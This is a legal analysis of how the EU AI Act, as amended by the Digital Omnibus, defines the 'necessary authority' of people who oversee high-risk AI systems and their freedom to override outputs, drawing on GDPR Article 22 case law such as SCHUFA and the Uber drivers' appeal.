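# Overseers' authority and freedom to depart from AI outputs under the EU AI Act

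## What does the AI Act ask of the people who oversee a high-risk system?

The Artificial Intelligence Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on AI. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. In July 2026, the EU issued an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

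The Act bans a few AI practices, leaves most uses alone, and places its strictest rules for permitted uses on systems it classes as high-risk. One of those rules is human oversight. A high-risk system must allow a person to monitor it and refuse its outputs, and under Article 26(2) the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary "authority". What counts as sufficient authority is open to dispute. An employee can have the right to refuse an output and still have good reason never to use it, for instance if every refusal holds up the queue, or if she will take the blame when her own judgement turns out to be wrong.

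### Which systems are high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk in two ways. The first is under product safety law, when the system is a safety component of a regulated product, or is itself such a product, and the product needs an assessment by an outside body. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example. The second is under Annex III, a list of sensitive uses. The Commission's examples include software that sorts CVs for recruiters, credit scoring that can lead to someone being refused a loan, and exam scoring. A provider may conclude that its Annex III system poses no significant risk and is therefore not high-risk, but it must document that assessment before selling the system.

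A high-risk system remains high-risk even if a person makes the final decision. The European Commission wrote in its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), published for comment in May, that human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high ..." (quoted in Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system*, 2026). Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High Risk AI Systems* summarises the reasoning: a human reviewer changes neither the system's purpose nor its area of use, and a high-risk system needs human oversight to comply with the Act anyway. So an employer cannot escape the rules by pointing out that a recruiter always makes the final choice. The guidelines are still a draft and will not be binding even when final, but it is hard to see how the Act could work if almost any system could avoid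 the high-risk classification by adding a nominal reviewer.

### Who owes what: providers and deployers

The Act splits its duties between two main parties, the provider and the deployer. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act, contains the current definitions. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name or trademark. A deployer uses an AI system under its authority, except for personal, non-professional activity.

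When a software company sells a supermarket chain a tool for ranking job applicants, the software company is the provider and the supermarket chain is the deployer. The recruiter who looks at the rankings is neither. The Act has no single word for her and refers only to the natural persons to whom the deployer assigns human oversight, so this report calls them "overseers" for short. The Act does almost everything it does for overseers by putting a duty on the provider or the deployer.

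An organisation's role under the Act can change. Data Protection Report notes that an organisation takes on a provider's duties if, for example, it adds its own branding to somebody else's high-risk system or builds an AI agent to sift CVs. The Act also covers providers and deployers outside the EU when someone uses the system's output inside it.

Roughly, the provider designs the oversight and the deployer staffs it. Article 14(3) allows two types of oversight measure. The provider can build a measure into the system, such as a button that lets the recruiter reject a ranking, or identify one for the deployer to carry out, such as having a second recruiter read a sample of the rejected CVs. In both cases the provider specifies oversight for a workplace that it does not run and may never see. It can use either type or both, as long as the measures fit the system's risks, its autonomy and the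 context of use.

### The five abilities in Article 14(4)

Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements.

Paragraph 4 then turns the general requirement into five things that the overseer must be able to do. In plain words, and following the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, they are:

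- (a) understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to spot malfunctions and unexpected results;
- (b) stay aware of the temptation to rely on the output too much;
- (c) interpret the output correctly (a recruiter needs to know whether a score of 80 is a predicted chance of success or just a place in the ranking);
- (d) decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
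- (e) intervene in the system's operation, or halt it safely with a "stop" button or something similar.

The provider must supply the system in such a way that overseers "are enabled, as appropriate and proportionate" to do these things. Because of that qualifier, a loan-scoring tool and a surgical robot can comply with the same paragraph in different ways. The provider complies by delivering a system that leaves these options open. Article 14(4) does not cover whether the supermarket then lets its recruiter use them, and the provider does not control that.

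Points (d) and (e) contain three separate powers, which are easy to run together.

An overseer's most ordinary power is to depart from a single output. Suppose the tool ranks an applicant 190th out of 200, but the recruiter reads the CV, thinks the applicant is strong and invites her to an interview. The tool keeps running and the other 199 rankings stand. The Act uses three verbs for this but does not define them. On an ordinary reading, the recruiter disregards a ranking when she decides as if it were not there, overrides it when she replaces it with her own decision, and reverses it when she undoes something that has already taken effect, such as a rejection letter.

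The recruiter can decline to use the system before it produces any output. She might read an applicant's CV herself, without running it through the software, because the applicant spent twenty years in a trade that the tool is known to handle badly. A count of overridden rankings would miss this choice because there was no ranking to override, though she kept the system out of the decision just as surely as if she had overridden one.

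Stopping the system is a much bigger step than overriding a single ranking. If the recruiter notices that the tool has put every applicant over fifty at the bottom, overriding the rankings one at a time is a poor remedy, and the right response may be to stop the tool. That affects every open case and every colleague who depends on the tool. Stopping can also be dangerous, for example if a surgical robot freezes in the middle of a cut, which is presumably why Article 14 requires the system to halt in a "safe state". A deployer could plausibly let every recruiter depart from rankings while keeping the stop button for one or two senior people. But it could not offer the stop button as a substitute for the right to depart, because people who can only accept a ranking or shut down the whole tool will accept many bad rankings.

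Article 14(5) adds a requirement for remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance by features such as their faces. The deployer may take no action on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. Where EU or national law considers this disproportionate, the rule does not apply to uses in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum. This safeguard differs from the power to depart from an output because the identification has no effect if the two reviewers do nothing. Article 14 sets no such default for other high-risk systems, so a deployer can let a ranking take effect unless somebody intervenes.

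### Automation bias, and a different problem

Point (b) refers to automation bias, which the Act describes as the tendency to automatically rely or over-rely on a system's output. Under the Act, this is a particular concern when a system supplies information or recommendations and a person, such as the recruiter, makes the decision.

Someone with automation bias does not see the error, because she trusts the ranking or has stopped checking. The overseer at issue here sees or suspects the error but follows the tool anyway. She thinks the applicant in 190th place deserves an interview, and she still rejects the applicant because doing otherwise would have bad consequences for her personally. In both cases the file shows a recruiter who agreed with the tool, but the remedies differ. Training and warnings may help a person who trusts the tool too much, but they do little for one who already doubts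 the output and has a quota to meet. They might even make her position worse, since she will notice more errors that she does not feel free to correct. Article 14(4) has a point on over-reliance but no equivalent point on pressure, so if the Act protects the doubting overseer, the protection has to come mainly from the deployer's duties.

### What Article 26 adds

Those duties are in Article 26, and four of its paragraphs matter for oversight. The wording is on the European Commission's *Article 26* page.

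Under paragraph 1, the deployer must take technical and organisational measures to ensure that it uses the system in accordance with the provider's instructions for use. These instructions are the provider's information about what the system is for and how to use it properly. Nothing in paragraph 1 obliges anyone to accept an individual output, such as a ranking or score. Where the instructions describe an override as one of the oversight measures, a deployer that forbids its staff to override the system is probably not using it as instructed.

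Paragraph 2 is the central provision. It requires the deployer to assign oversight to individual people who have the "necessary competence, training and authority" and the support they need. The deployer therefore has to choose a particular person, not just name a committee, and make sure that person has all four. It can hire for competence and pay for training. Authority and support depend much more on how it runs the workplace afterwards, including who can overrule the overseer, how many cases she gets in a day, and what happens to her when she rejects the system's output.

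Those are mostly matters of internal organisation. Under paragraph 3, the duties in paragraphs 1 and 2 are without prejudice to the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources and activities to implement the oversight measures that the provider has indicated. The supermarket may therefore decide how many recruiters review rankings, what grade they hold and whom they report to. It would be odd, however, to rely on that freedom for an arrangement that stops the measures from working. Paragraph 3 also leaves other EU and national obligations in place, and Article 2(11) allows member states to keep or adopt rules on employers' use of AI that are more favourable to workers.

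Paragraph 5 requires the deployer to monitor the system as a whole on the basis of its instructions. If the deployer has reason to think that the system may present a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and, without undue delay, tell the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority (the national body that enforces these rules). The deployer must report serious incidents immediately. These include breaches of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, as well as deaths and injuries. Banks and other financial institutions can satisfy the monitoring duty by following the governance rules that already apply to them.

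Suspension under Article 26(5) resembles the overseer's stop button, but the duty to suspend falls on the deployer rather than the overseer. She is likely to be the first to notice a problem, since she sees the outputs every day. Article 26 gives her no reporting duty of her own and no direct channel to the authority, so what the deployer knows will depend on whether she feels able to report problems to it.

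The provider must make it possible to depart from the system's outputs, and the deployer must choose an overseer who is able to do so and make sure she can in practice. If a recruiter has a working override button but her manager has told her not to use it, the provider has done its part under Article 14, and any breach is the deployer's.

### When the duties apply

None of this binds deployers yet. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2027 for systems in regulated products, but the Digital Omnibus moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The European Union justified the delay by citing late technical standards and member states that had not set up their authorities in time. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, as updated by its research service in October 2026, shows that only one harmonised standard for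 AI systems had appeared, on quality management, and that the rest were still in development.

The Omnibus did not change the wording on oversight. It amends many articles, including 11, 17, 25 and 27, but not 14 or 26. The Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which flags amended passages, flags none in Article 14. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) complains that the reform was "more cosmetic than real" and that Brussels only gave itself more time. Her objection that the Act still overregulates high-risk systems is debatable, but her description of the reform is accurate for human oversight. The nearest thing to a substantive change is in Article 4, on AI literacy. Organisations no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of it among their staff, only to take measures to support its development. Overseers are still subject to the stricter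 requirement in Article 26(2) to have the necessary competence and training.

Some smaller changes affect who will benefit. For AI in regulated products, the Commission can now limit the application of Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 where product law gives equivalent protection. This power covers Article 14 but not Article 26. Machinery is no longer under the main regime. The Commission must add requirements reflecting Article 14 to the separate machinery regulation, but Article 26 is not among the provisions to be carried over, so the duty to give overseers authority will not reach AI safety components in machines by that route.

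Older systems are a larger gap. Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The date that counts is when the first unit of that type and model went on sale. A supermarket that buys its ranking tool in 2029 could therefore fall outside Article 26(2), if the provider sold the same model before December 2027 and has not significantly changed its design since. For systems intended for public authorities, such as a benefits office's scoring system, the exemption is temporary, and providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030.

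The Omnibus also added Article 26 to the provisions on which the Commission must issue guidelines. Those guidelines would be the obvious place to explain what authority an overseer needs.

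## What does "necessary authority" in Article 26(2) mean?

Article 3 of the Act defines more than sixty terms, but not "authority" as Article 26(2) uses it. No court appears to have ruled on the provision, which is unsurprising because the duty does not bind deployers yet. *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026), a guide by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, notes that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act with binding effect.

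There are two main ways to read the phrase. On the formal reading, a deployer complies once it has given the overseer the right to depart from outputs and the means to do it. If the recruiter's job description allows her to reject any ranking and the software has a working button to do so, the supermarket has done enough. On the substantive reading, she must also be able to use that right without undue loss of time, effort, standing or pay, and without undue exposure to blame. A supermarket that gave her the right and then marked her down at every appraisal for using it would comply only on the formal reading.

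EU lawyers have a settled method for interpreting disputed terms like this one. They consider the ordinary meaning of the words, then the surrounding text and related law, then the purpose. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on how to interpret a different AI text, sets out these steps and adds two general principles, proportionality and *effet utile*. Under *effet utile*, lawyers should prefer a reading that gives the provision practical effect when several readings are possible.

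### The wording

In English, "authority" can mean a conferred power, as when a manager has authority to sign contracts up to €10,000. It can also mean standing, the quality that makes colleagues defer to an experienced surgeon. An employer can confer the power with one line in a job description, but it cannot create standing that way. The French and Spanish versions of Article 26(2) use *autorité* and *autoridad*, which have the same two senses. The German version uses the narrower word *Befugnis*, which means an entitlement to do something. A German lawyer would look for the source of that entitlement in a statute, a contract or an internal rule. The German text does not use *Autorität*, which can mean standing.

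This supports the formal reading slightly. In its 1982 *CILFIT* judgment, the Court of Justice held that all language versions are equally authentic and that interpreting EU law involves comparing them. It also held that legal terms do not necessarily mean the same in EU law as in national law, so German administrative law cannot settle what *Befugnis* means here. The four versions do not really conflict, since all of them cover a conferred power. The comparison suggests that Article 26(2) is mainly about the power to act and that the overseer need not be senior or widely respected. It leaves open whether a power still counts when using it has negative consequences for its holder.

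Article 26(2) does not specify what the overseer's authority must be necessary for. Under Recital 91, in the Act's explanatory preamble, overseers should have the competence, training and authority "to properly fulfil those tasks". Recital 73 similarly refers to the authority "to carry out that role". Recitals do not bind by themselves and cannot override an article, but courts regularly use them to resolve this kind of ambiguity. The overseer's authority therefore has to match her task, which Article 14 describes.

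Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, discuss a hiring tool whose provider has set its own fairness threshold: the tool should select every group at no less than 80% of the rate of the most selected group. Ten women and ten men apply, and the tool picks three women and four men. The rates are 30% and 40%, a ratio of 75%, so the tool has missed the threshold. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the overseer does not have to treat this result as unfair, because the provider's threshold does not bind her. Oversight under Article 14 protects fundamental rights as well as accuracy, so she should apply EU non-discrimination law. If they are right, a supermarket's recruiters lack the necessary authority if they may correct only factual slips, such as a misread date on a CV. They also need to be able to reject a ranking that is accurate by the provider's measure but discriminatory.

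The word "necessary" also limits how much authority the overseer must have. The recruiter does not need authority to hire people, rewrite the software or set the store's budget, because she can oversee the rankings without it.

Article 26(2) mentions "necessary support" separately from "necessary authority". Lawyers normally assume that different words in a provision have different meanings. If "authority" already covered everything an overseer needs in order to act freely, "support" would add little, which favours the formal reading. But the support requirement also gives the substantive reading a second basis in the text, because support plausibly includes enough time for each case, access to the file, and someone to ask. The German version makes this clearer. It requires the deployer to *provide* the overseers with the necessary support, which suggests a duty that continues after it has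 appointed them.

Much of the dispute about "authority" may therefore really be about "support". A recruiter who gets 300 rankings a day and has thirty seconds for each may have all the authority she needs and still lack support. Punishment, such as cutting her bonus whenever she departs from a ranking, is harder to classify. The employer is then acting against a power it gave her rather than failing to help her, so if Article 26(2) forbids this, the natural basis is "authority".

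### The surrounding provisions

Under Article 14(4)(d), the overseer can use the power to depart "in any particular situation". Suppose the supermarket allows each recruiter ten departures per hiring round. A recruiter who has used all ten cannot depart from an eleventh bad ranking. That is a defect on either reading, because she no longer has the power that Article 14(4)(d) describes.

The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" in Article 14(4) softens this where little is at stake. But where a wrong output can deprive someone of a livelihood, a proportionate arrangement gives the overseer more discretion, and a deployer could hardly use the phrase to justify giving her less.

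The only other provision of the Act that uses the phrase "competence, training and authority" is Article 14(5), on the two-person check for remote biometric identification. "Authority" is unlikely to mean rank there, since nothing in the rule requires the two reviewers to be senior. They need to be entitled to confirm or refuse an identification. If the word has the same meaning in Article 26(2), this supports reading it mainly as the power to decide.

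An ordinary overseer can be in a much harder position than the two confirmers in Article 14(5). Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish between a person who works as a "gate", without whose contribution nothing takes effect, and one who works as a "switch", who can only prevent or change an output that otherwise goes ahead by default. The two confirmers are gates, so either of them can block an identification by not confirming it. A recruiter is a switch if rejection letters go out automatically unless she steps in. To stop one, she has to act against the default, usually visibly. The same formal authority is therefore easier to use as a gate than as a switch. Baum and Laux also argue that the right place in the process is not enough, and that the person needs the "capacities, information, and authority" to make it effective. This bears on the Act's terms, although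 they do not set out to interpret them.

The two-person rule requires the two checks to be separate from each other, but it does not require independence from the deployer. Recital 73 allows both people to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the person operating the system. If the Act accepts this under its strict rule for facial recognition, "authority" in Article 26(2) can hardly require an overseer outside the employer's hierarchy.

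The formal reading relies most on Article 26(3), under which the duties in paragraphs 1 and 2 are "without prejudice to" the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources and activities. In EU legislation, this phrase ordinarily means that whatever follows it continues to apply. Pay, targets, appraisals and reporting lines are ways of organising resources and activities. On a quick reading, paragraph 3 therefore leaves them to the deployer, and the duty to assign people with authority does not affect them.

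That is hard to sustain because, under the rest of the sentence, the freedom exists "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider". Deciding how many recruiters review rankings is a choice of that kind, but a pay deduction for every rejected ranking is difficult to describe as a way of implementing oversight. Where the provider's instructions don't cover how to handle departures, though, the paragraph does not help either side much.

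Commentators disagree about how much Article 26 requires of deployers. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, find that the Act imposes "only minimal obligations" on deployers to implement oversight measures. In their view, the general duty to follow the provider's instructions does not clearly extend to setting up complex oversight, and the monitoring duty only requires deployers to observe the system passively and suspend its use if a risk appears. On this reading, providers must design for oversight and tell deployers how to achieve it, but deployers do not have to carry it out. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, reads the same article as requiring deployers to implement the oversight measures in line with the instructions.

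The text of the Act supports Levitina's view. Article 13 requires the provider to describe the oversight measures in the instructions for use, Article 26(1) requires the deployer to follow those instructions, and Article 26(3) assumes that the deployer is implementing the measures. Gardhouse and colleagues are still right on the narrower point that a deployer with vague instructions has a vague duty. They also call the assignment of competent overseers "the only explicit obligation relating to oversight" in the deployer's part of the Act, and they describe these overseers as having the authority to take appropriate action when needed. If that is the only explicit obligation, a formal reading of Article 26(2) would leave the deployer with very little to do beyond paperwork.

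### How the phrase got into the article

The European Commission's original proposal of April 2021 contained the words "necessary competence, training and authority" only in Recital 48. Under that recital, the provider's oversight measures were to guarantee, where appropriate, that overseers had these attributes. This was an odd place for authority, since a provider cannot guarantee what authority a deployer gives its staff. Article 29 of the proposal, which became Article 26, required "users" (the proposal's word for deployers) to follow the instructions. It already protected their discretion to organise their own resources, but did not require them to give anyone authority.

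The Council, which represents the member states' governments, changed that in its negotiating position of December 2022. It added a paragraph to Article 29 requiring users to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This moved the phrase from the preamble into a binding duty, which fell on the organisation that runs the workplace instead of the provider. The Council also made the new duty subject to the user's organisational discretion, so the tension between paragraphs 2 and 3 of Article 26 has been there from the start.

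Parliament's June 2023 version of Article 29 instead required deployers to ensure that overseers were competent, properly qualified and trained, and had the resources to supervise the system effectively. Its version of Article 14 gave overseers "the necessary support and authority to exercise that function". Parliament also added competence, training and authority to the two-person rule.

The final Article 26(2) is roughly the Council's sentence with Parliament's "necessary support" added at the end. It omits Parliament's reference to resources for effective supervision. Laux and Ruschemeier observe that lawmakers had discussed shifting a significant part of oversight to deployers and that the final Article 14 does not reflect this. Article 26(2) does, however, include some of that shift.

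This history gives some support to both readings. Lawmakers turned a phrase with no binding force into a duty for the deployer, which controls pay, targets and appraisals. This suggests that they wanted more than a line in a job description. But they also had broader wording available, on resources and effective supervision, and chose a shorter text. None of the texts expressly protected overseers from instructions or penalties. The Court of Justice tends to use drafting history to confirm an interpretation it has already reached from a provision's text and purpose, and this history shows no clear intention that could confirm either reading. It does rule out the view that authority is the provider's concern and the deployer can leave it to the software.

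### What the Commission has said about human involvement

The only detailed official guidance so far, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), addresses the related question of which systems are high-risk. It does not interpret Article 26(2), but several passages show how the Commission thinks about what a human contributes to a decision.

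The most useful one concerns an exemption for systems that look for deviations from earlier decision-making patterns. Such a system can escape the high-risk rules if, among other things, it is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment "without proper human review". The Act does not define "proper". The Commission reads it to mean that the review should be "meaningful and comprehensive", and that the reviewer should weigh the system's result together with the elements that went into the original assessment. The system should also give the reviewer information about the discrepancy, not just flag it. The Commission therefore read an undefined adjective about human involvement to require more than the presence of a reviewer.

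That gives some support to the substantive reading, but the analogy is loose. The Commission interprets exemptions from the high-risk rules narrowly, which gives it a reason to read "proper" strictly. The passage also concerns how thorough the review is. A reviewer could study every document in the file, conclude that the system is wrong, and still not dare to act on that conclusion.

Elsewhere, the draft covers systems that only prepare a human decision. A tool that gives a benefits official general information, such as the relevant legal provisions, may qualify for an exemption. A tool that produces a specific recommendation or evaluation of the case may not, because in the Commission's view it "plays a decisive role in the assessment or the decision", even though the official formally decides. The premise is that a recommendation influences the decision even when the official has the right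 to reject it.

The Commission gives an example that could matter to employers who want to monitor their overseers. A tool compares recruiters' decisions with earlier patterns and, in doing so, evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. This is profiling, so the exemption is unavailable and the tool is itself high-risk. By contrast, a quality-assurance tool that reports deviations in completed eligibility checks could qualify for the exemption, as long as it does not evaluate staff performance, such as for an annual appraisal. A supermarket that bought AI to find recruiters who deviate too often might therefore have a second high-risk system and need to assign an overseer to it as well.

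The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026 and appears not to have published a final version by early December. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a compliance vendor's article, reports that the Commission extended the consultation from 23 June to 23 July and plans to adopt the final text by the end of the year. SRD Rechtsanwälte, writing before the extension, found no formal timetable. Secure Privacy expects market surveillance authorities to use the final version as their starting point, but it will cover only classification, so deployers will have to wait for the Commission's guidelines on Article 26 for guidance on "authority".

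Technical standards are unlikely to clarify what "necessary authority" means. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), the draft standard that covers human oversight was still a confidential working document in early 2026, with completion planned for the last quarter. It implements Article 14, which binds providers. Under Article 40, a company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers, but these are requirements for the system. Even a perfect standard for override buttons would not cover how a supermarket should treat a recruiter who uses one.

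### The case for the formal reading

The formal reading can sound like a loophole, but there are serious arguments for it, and a court might well adopt it.

The Act explicitly guarantees independence for some bodies, but not for overseers. Article 70 requires national authorities to exercise their powers "independently, impartially and without bias". Article 31 requires the outside bodies that assess high-risk products to be independent of the providers they assess. Article 87 extends EU whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the Act, but rejecting a ranking is not the same as reporting a breach. Other EU laws, such as the Platform Work Directive, expressly protect certain reviewers from dismissal. When lawmakers include such protection in some provisions and leave it out of another, lawyers usually infer that the omission was deliberate.

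The code of practice for general-purpose AI models shows what a fuller provision could look like. As the European Commission report describes it, the code requires providers to define who is responsible for managing systemic risk. It separately requires them to give those people appropriate resources, including staff, money and access to information, and to promote a healthy risk culture. Article 26(2) covers responsibility and resources in one word each and doesn't mention culture. The code is later than the Act and applies to different companies, so it is weak evidence of what lawmakers intended in 2024, but it does show that drafters can regulate workplace culture explicitly.

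A more serious objection concerns legal certainty. Breaching Article 26 can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, and EU law requires the basis for a penalty to be clear and foreseeable. The phrase "undue cost" is not in the Act. Every departure places some burden on the recruiter, who spends ten minutes on the CV, types two lines of explanation, and perhaps gets a raised eyebrow from a colleague, and it is unclear when that burden becomes undue. A supermarket can check whether its job descriptions give recruiters the right to depart, but not how nervous each recruiter feels about doing so.

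Proof would also be difficult. Laux and Ruschemeier examine how someone could prove in a legal dispute that automation bias had affected an overseer. A single decision will rarely show it, and proof would usually take many data points or an experiment. They conclude that the practical route is for experts to review the conditions in which the oversight took place. Pressure would be similarly hard to prove, since the file does not show why a recruiter accepted a ranking.

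Employers also have a legitimate interest in how their staff use the power. The supermarket is accountable for its hiring decisions. If a recruiter rejects rankings to invite her friends, the supermarket must be able to discipline her, and a rule that protected every departure would prevent that. More departures also may not always produce better decisions.

Levitina's article provides indirect support. She worries that the Act's requirements on the quality of overseers may exist "only on paper", because deployers do not explicitly have to show that their overseers have the competence they need. She proposes whistleblower protections and safeguards against retaliation, so that fear for their jobs does not deter staff from challenging automated decisions. She plainly sympathises with the substantive position, but she presents these safeguards as something deployers *could* introduce, and she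 warns that without legal mandates deployers may do only the minimum. If Article 26(2) already prohibited retaliation, her proposal would be partly unnecessary.

### The case for the substantive reading

The opposing argument starts from the purpose of Article 14, which requires effective oversight in order to reduce risks to people. A right to depart from the AI's output does not reduce those risks if nobody uses it. If the principle of *effet utile* has any force here, it favours the reading under which the recruiter can in practice keep the 190th-ranked applicant under consideration.

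Laux and Ruschemeier develop a version of this argument for automation bias. They argue that providers have not done their part just by warning overseers about it, because the Act makes effectiveness the legal standard, and the requirement loses its meaning if nobody assesses whether the measures achieve their goal. They also argue that the competence, training and support required by Article 26(2) should depend on what Article 14 requires of overseers, so deployers plausibly have a duty to counter automation bias as far as they control its causes. Laux and Ruschemeier list workload and the working environment among these causes.

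Their discussion covers competence, training and support, but not authority. Extending it to authority is a small further step, because the employer has at least as much control over what overseers stand to lose by departing from an AI output as it has over their inattention. It writes the bonus scheme and the appraisal form, and it chooses the targets. If a deployer has to deal with the causes of poor oversight that it controls, it is hard to see why it should be excused from dealing with those it created.

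Automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act mentions, which suggests to Laux and Ruschemeier that lawmakers regard wrongly rejecting an output as less serious than wrongly following one. A workplace that penalizes overseers for rejecting outputs and never for following them has the opposite priorities. But Laux and Ruschemeier also caution that overseers who correct too much can harm the people the Act is meant to protect.

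The formal reading is hard to defend in an extreme case. If the supermarket gave every recruiter the right to reject rankings but dismissed each one who did, few judges would accept that the recruiters had the necessary authority. A defender of the formal reading can reply that the dismissals in effect withdraw the right, because the recruiters may not use it. That is a fair answer, but it means that the job description alone does not settle whether recruiters have authority. If dismissal can cancel the right, perhaps a €200 deduction for every departure can too. The penalties differ in degree, so somebody has to decide how severe a penalty must be to cancel the right.

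A court can use the purpose of Article 26(2) to choose between meanings that the words can bear, but not to add a guarantee of independence that lawmakers left out. The wording, the recitals and the two-person rule all point to an employee who remains subject to her employer's management. Reading the provision to protect her from every adverse consequence of departing from an AI output would go well beyond the text.

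A limited version of the substantive reading is probably the most defensible. "Necessary" ties the overseer's authority to her task, and the task includes rejecting outputs. A deployer therefore falls short when its own rules penalise overseers simply for departing from outputs, because it then withdraws part of the authority that Article 26(2) requires it to give. It does not fall short merely because departing takes some effort, a manager asks for an explanation, or a recruiter who departs for bad reasons has to answer for it. On this view, a burden is undue mainly because the deployer attaches it to departing itself, whatever the merits of the case.

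This version also meets part of the objection about legal certainty. The supermarket has to check whether its bonus scheme, targets and appraisal criteria leave a recruiter who is right to reject a ranking worse off than if she had accepted it. It does not have to establish what its recruiters are thinking. An authority could ask for the same documents.

A breach is harder to establish when a recruiter is afraid to depart from the tool's output even though no rule penalises it, because she remembers what happened to a colleague or because everyone knows that a manager trusts the tool. The deployer has attached no identifiable penalty to the decision, so a lack of "authority" becomes a strained basis for a breach. "Necessary support" might cover the case, if support includes a manager who stands behind a reasonable decision that turns out badly. The text does not rule out this reading, but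 this is where a deployer could most credibly argue that it had no way of knowing what the law required.

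## What do other EU laws say about a reviewer's power and protection?

Two EU laws go further than Article 26(2) of the AI Act. Under data protection law, an organisation that says a person made a decision may have to show that the person had real influence on it. Under a 2024 labour law, companies that manage work through apps may not punish overseers for doing their job. Both laws are relevant to what "authority" means in the AI Act. They could be read as a guide to the word's meaning, or as evidence that the AI Act requires less, since lawmakers state stronger requirements explicitly when they want them.

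### Meaningful and token involvement under the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to face a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing a loan or job application would normally count. Levitina describes this right as in effect a general ban. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, that EU or national law authorises, or to which the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person can usually ask for a human to look at the decision.

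Because of the word "solely", the ban applies if the supermarket's software rejects applicants without anybody looking at them, but not if a recruiter makes a genuine decision about each one. An organisation therefore has a strong incentive to put a person somewhere in the process and say that she decided.

Europe's data protection authorities said in guidelines of February 2018, known as WP251, that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by "fabricating human involvement". The oversight has to be meaningful, and the person doing it needs the "authority and competence to change the decision" and should consider all the relevant data. If someone routinely applies the computer's result without influencing it, the decision is still solely automated. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, a guidance note from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), quotes this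 passage.

The AI Act's phrase "competence, training and authority" resembles WP251's wording, but WP251 treats authority as only one part of meaningful involvement. A reviewer with the authority to change every decision still fails that test if she never thinks about any of them.

The AEPD splits the test into four parts. The first is competence in the legal sense, meaning the organisation has given the reviewer the power to alter the outcome. A prison officer who may not change a prediction of reoffending, or the parole decision based on it, lacks that power. The second part is training. The third is independence and diligence, for which the AEPD recommends checking whether pressure from inside or outside the organisation deters the reviewer from disputing an output. Its examples are an organisation that discourages doubts about the system because it has invested in it, a limit on how many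 outputs reviewers may dispute, and harm to the reviewer or somebody else from disputing one. The last part is means, including time. A reviewer who gets 100 reports a day, each 100 pages long, would have to read about 21 pages a minute.

The third part describes the recruiter's problem almost exactly. A checklist from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, also mentions reprisals. But the AEPD's list partly supports both readings of Article 26(2). It supports the substantive reading because, under it, pressure can make a reviewer's involvement meaningless even if she has the formal power to decide. It supports the other reading because it puts that power under its first heading and pressure under another. A deployer's lawyer could point out that Article 26(2) lists competence, training, authority and support, but not independence. Neither the AEPD's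 note nor WP251 binds a court.

### What courts have looked at

In the leading cases on Article 22, courts have mostly looked past the reviewer's formal power.

The Court of Justice decided *SCHUFA* (C-634/21) on 7 December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay their debts and passes the scores to banks. A woman who had been refused a loan after a poor score asked the agency what data it held about her and how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the weightings as a trade secret. On Article 22 of the GDPR, it argued that it only supplied a score and that the bank made the decision.

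The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, perform or end a contract. It relied on the referring German court's finding that banks refused the loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. The Court was also worried that there would be a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, because the applicant would have to ask the bank to explain a score that only SCHUFA could explain.

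In *SCHUFA*, the Court looked at what normally followed from a low score. Its ruling did not depend on whether bank staff had the formal power to lend anyway, though they may well have had it. The Court did not ask why banks followed the score. A loan officer might do so because the score is a good predictor, or because her manager questions every exception. The ruling treats both situations alike, so it can help an applicant show that a system effectively decides, but it gives little guidance on what a bank owes its loan officers.

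On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the role of human reviewers in a case brought by drivers whose accounts Uber had closed over suspected fraud. Uber said that a specialised team of employees had investigated the signals from its software and made the decisions. The district court had accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court did not, because Uber had not shown that the employees' involvement was much more than purely symbolic. Among other things, Uber had not made clear how qualified the employees were, and nobody had spoken to the drivers personally before closing their accounts.

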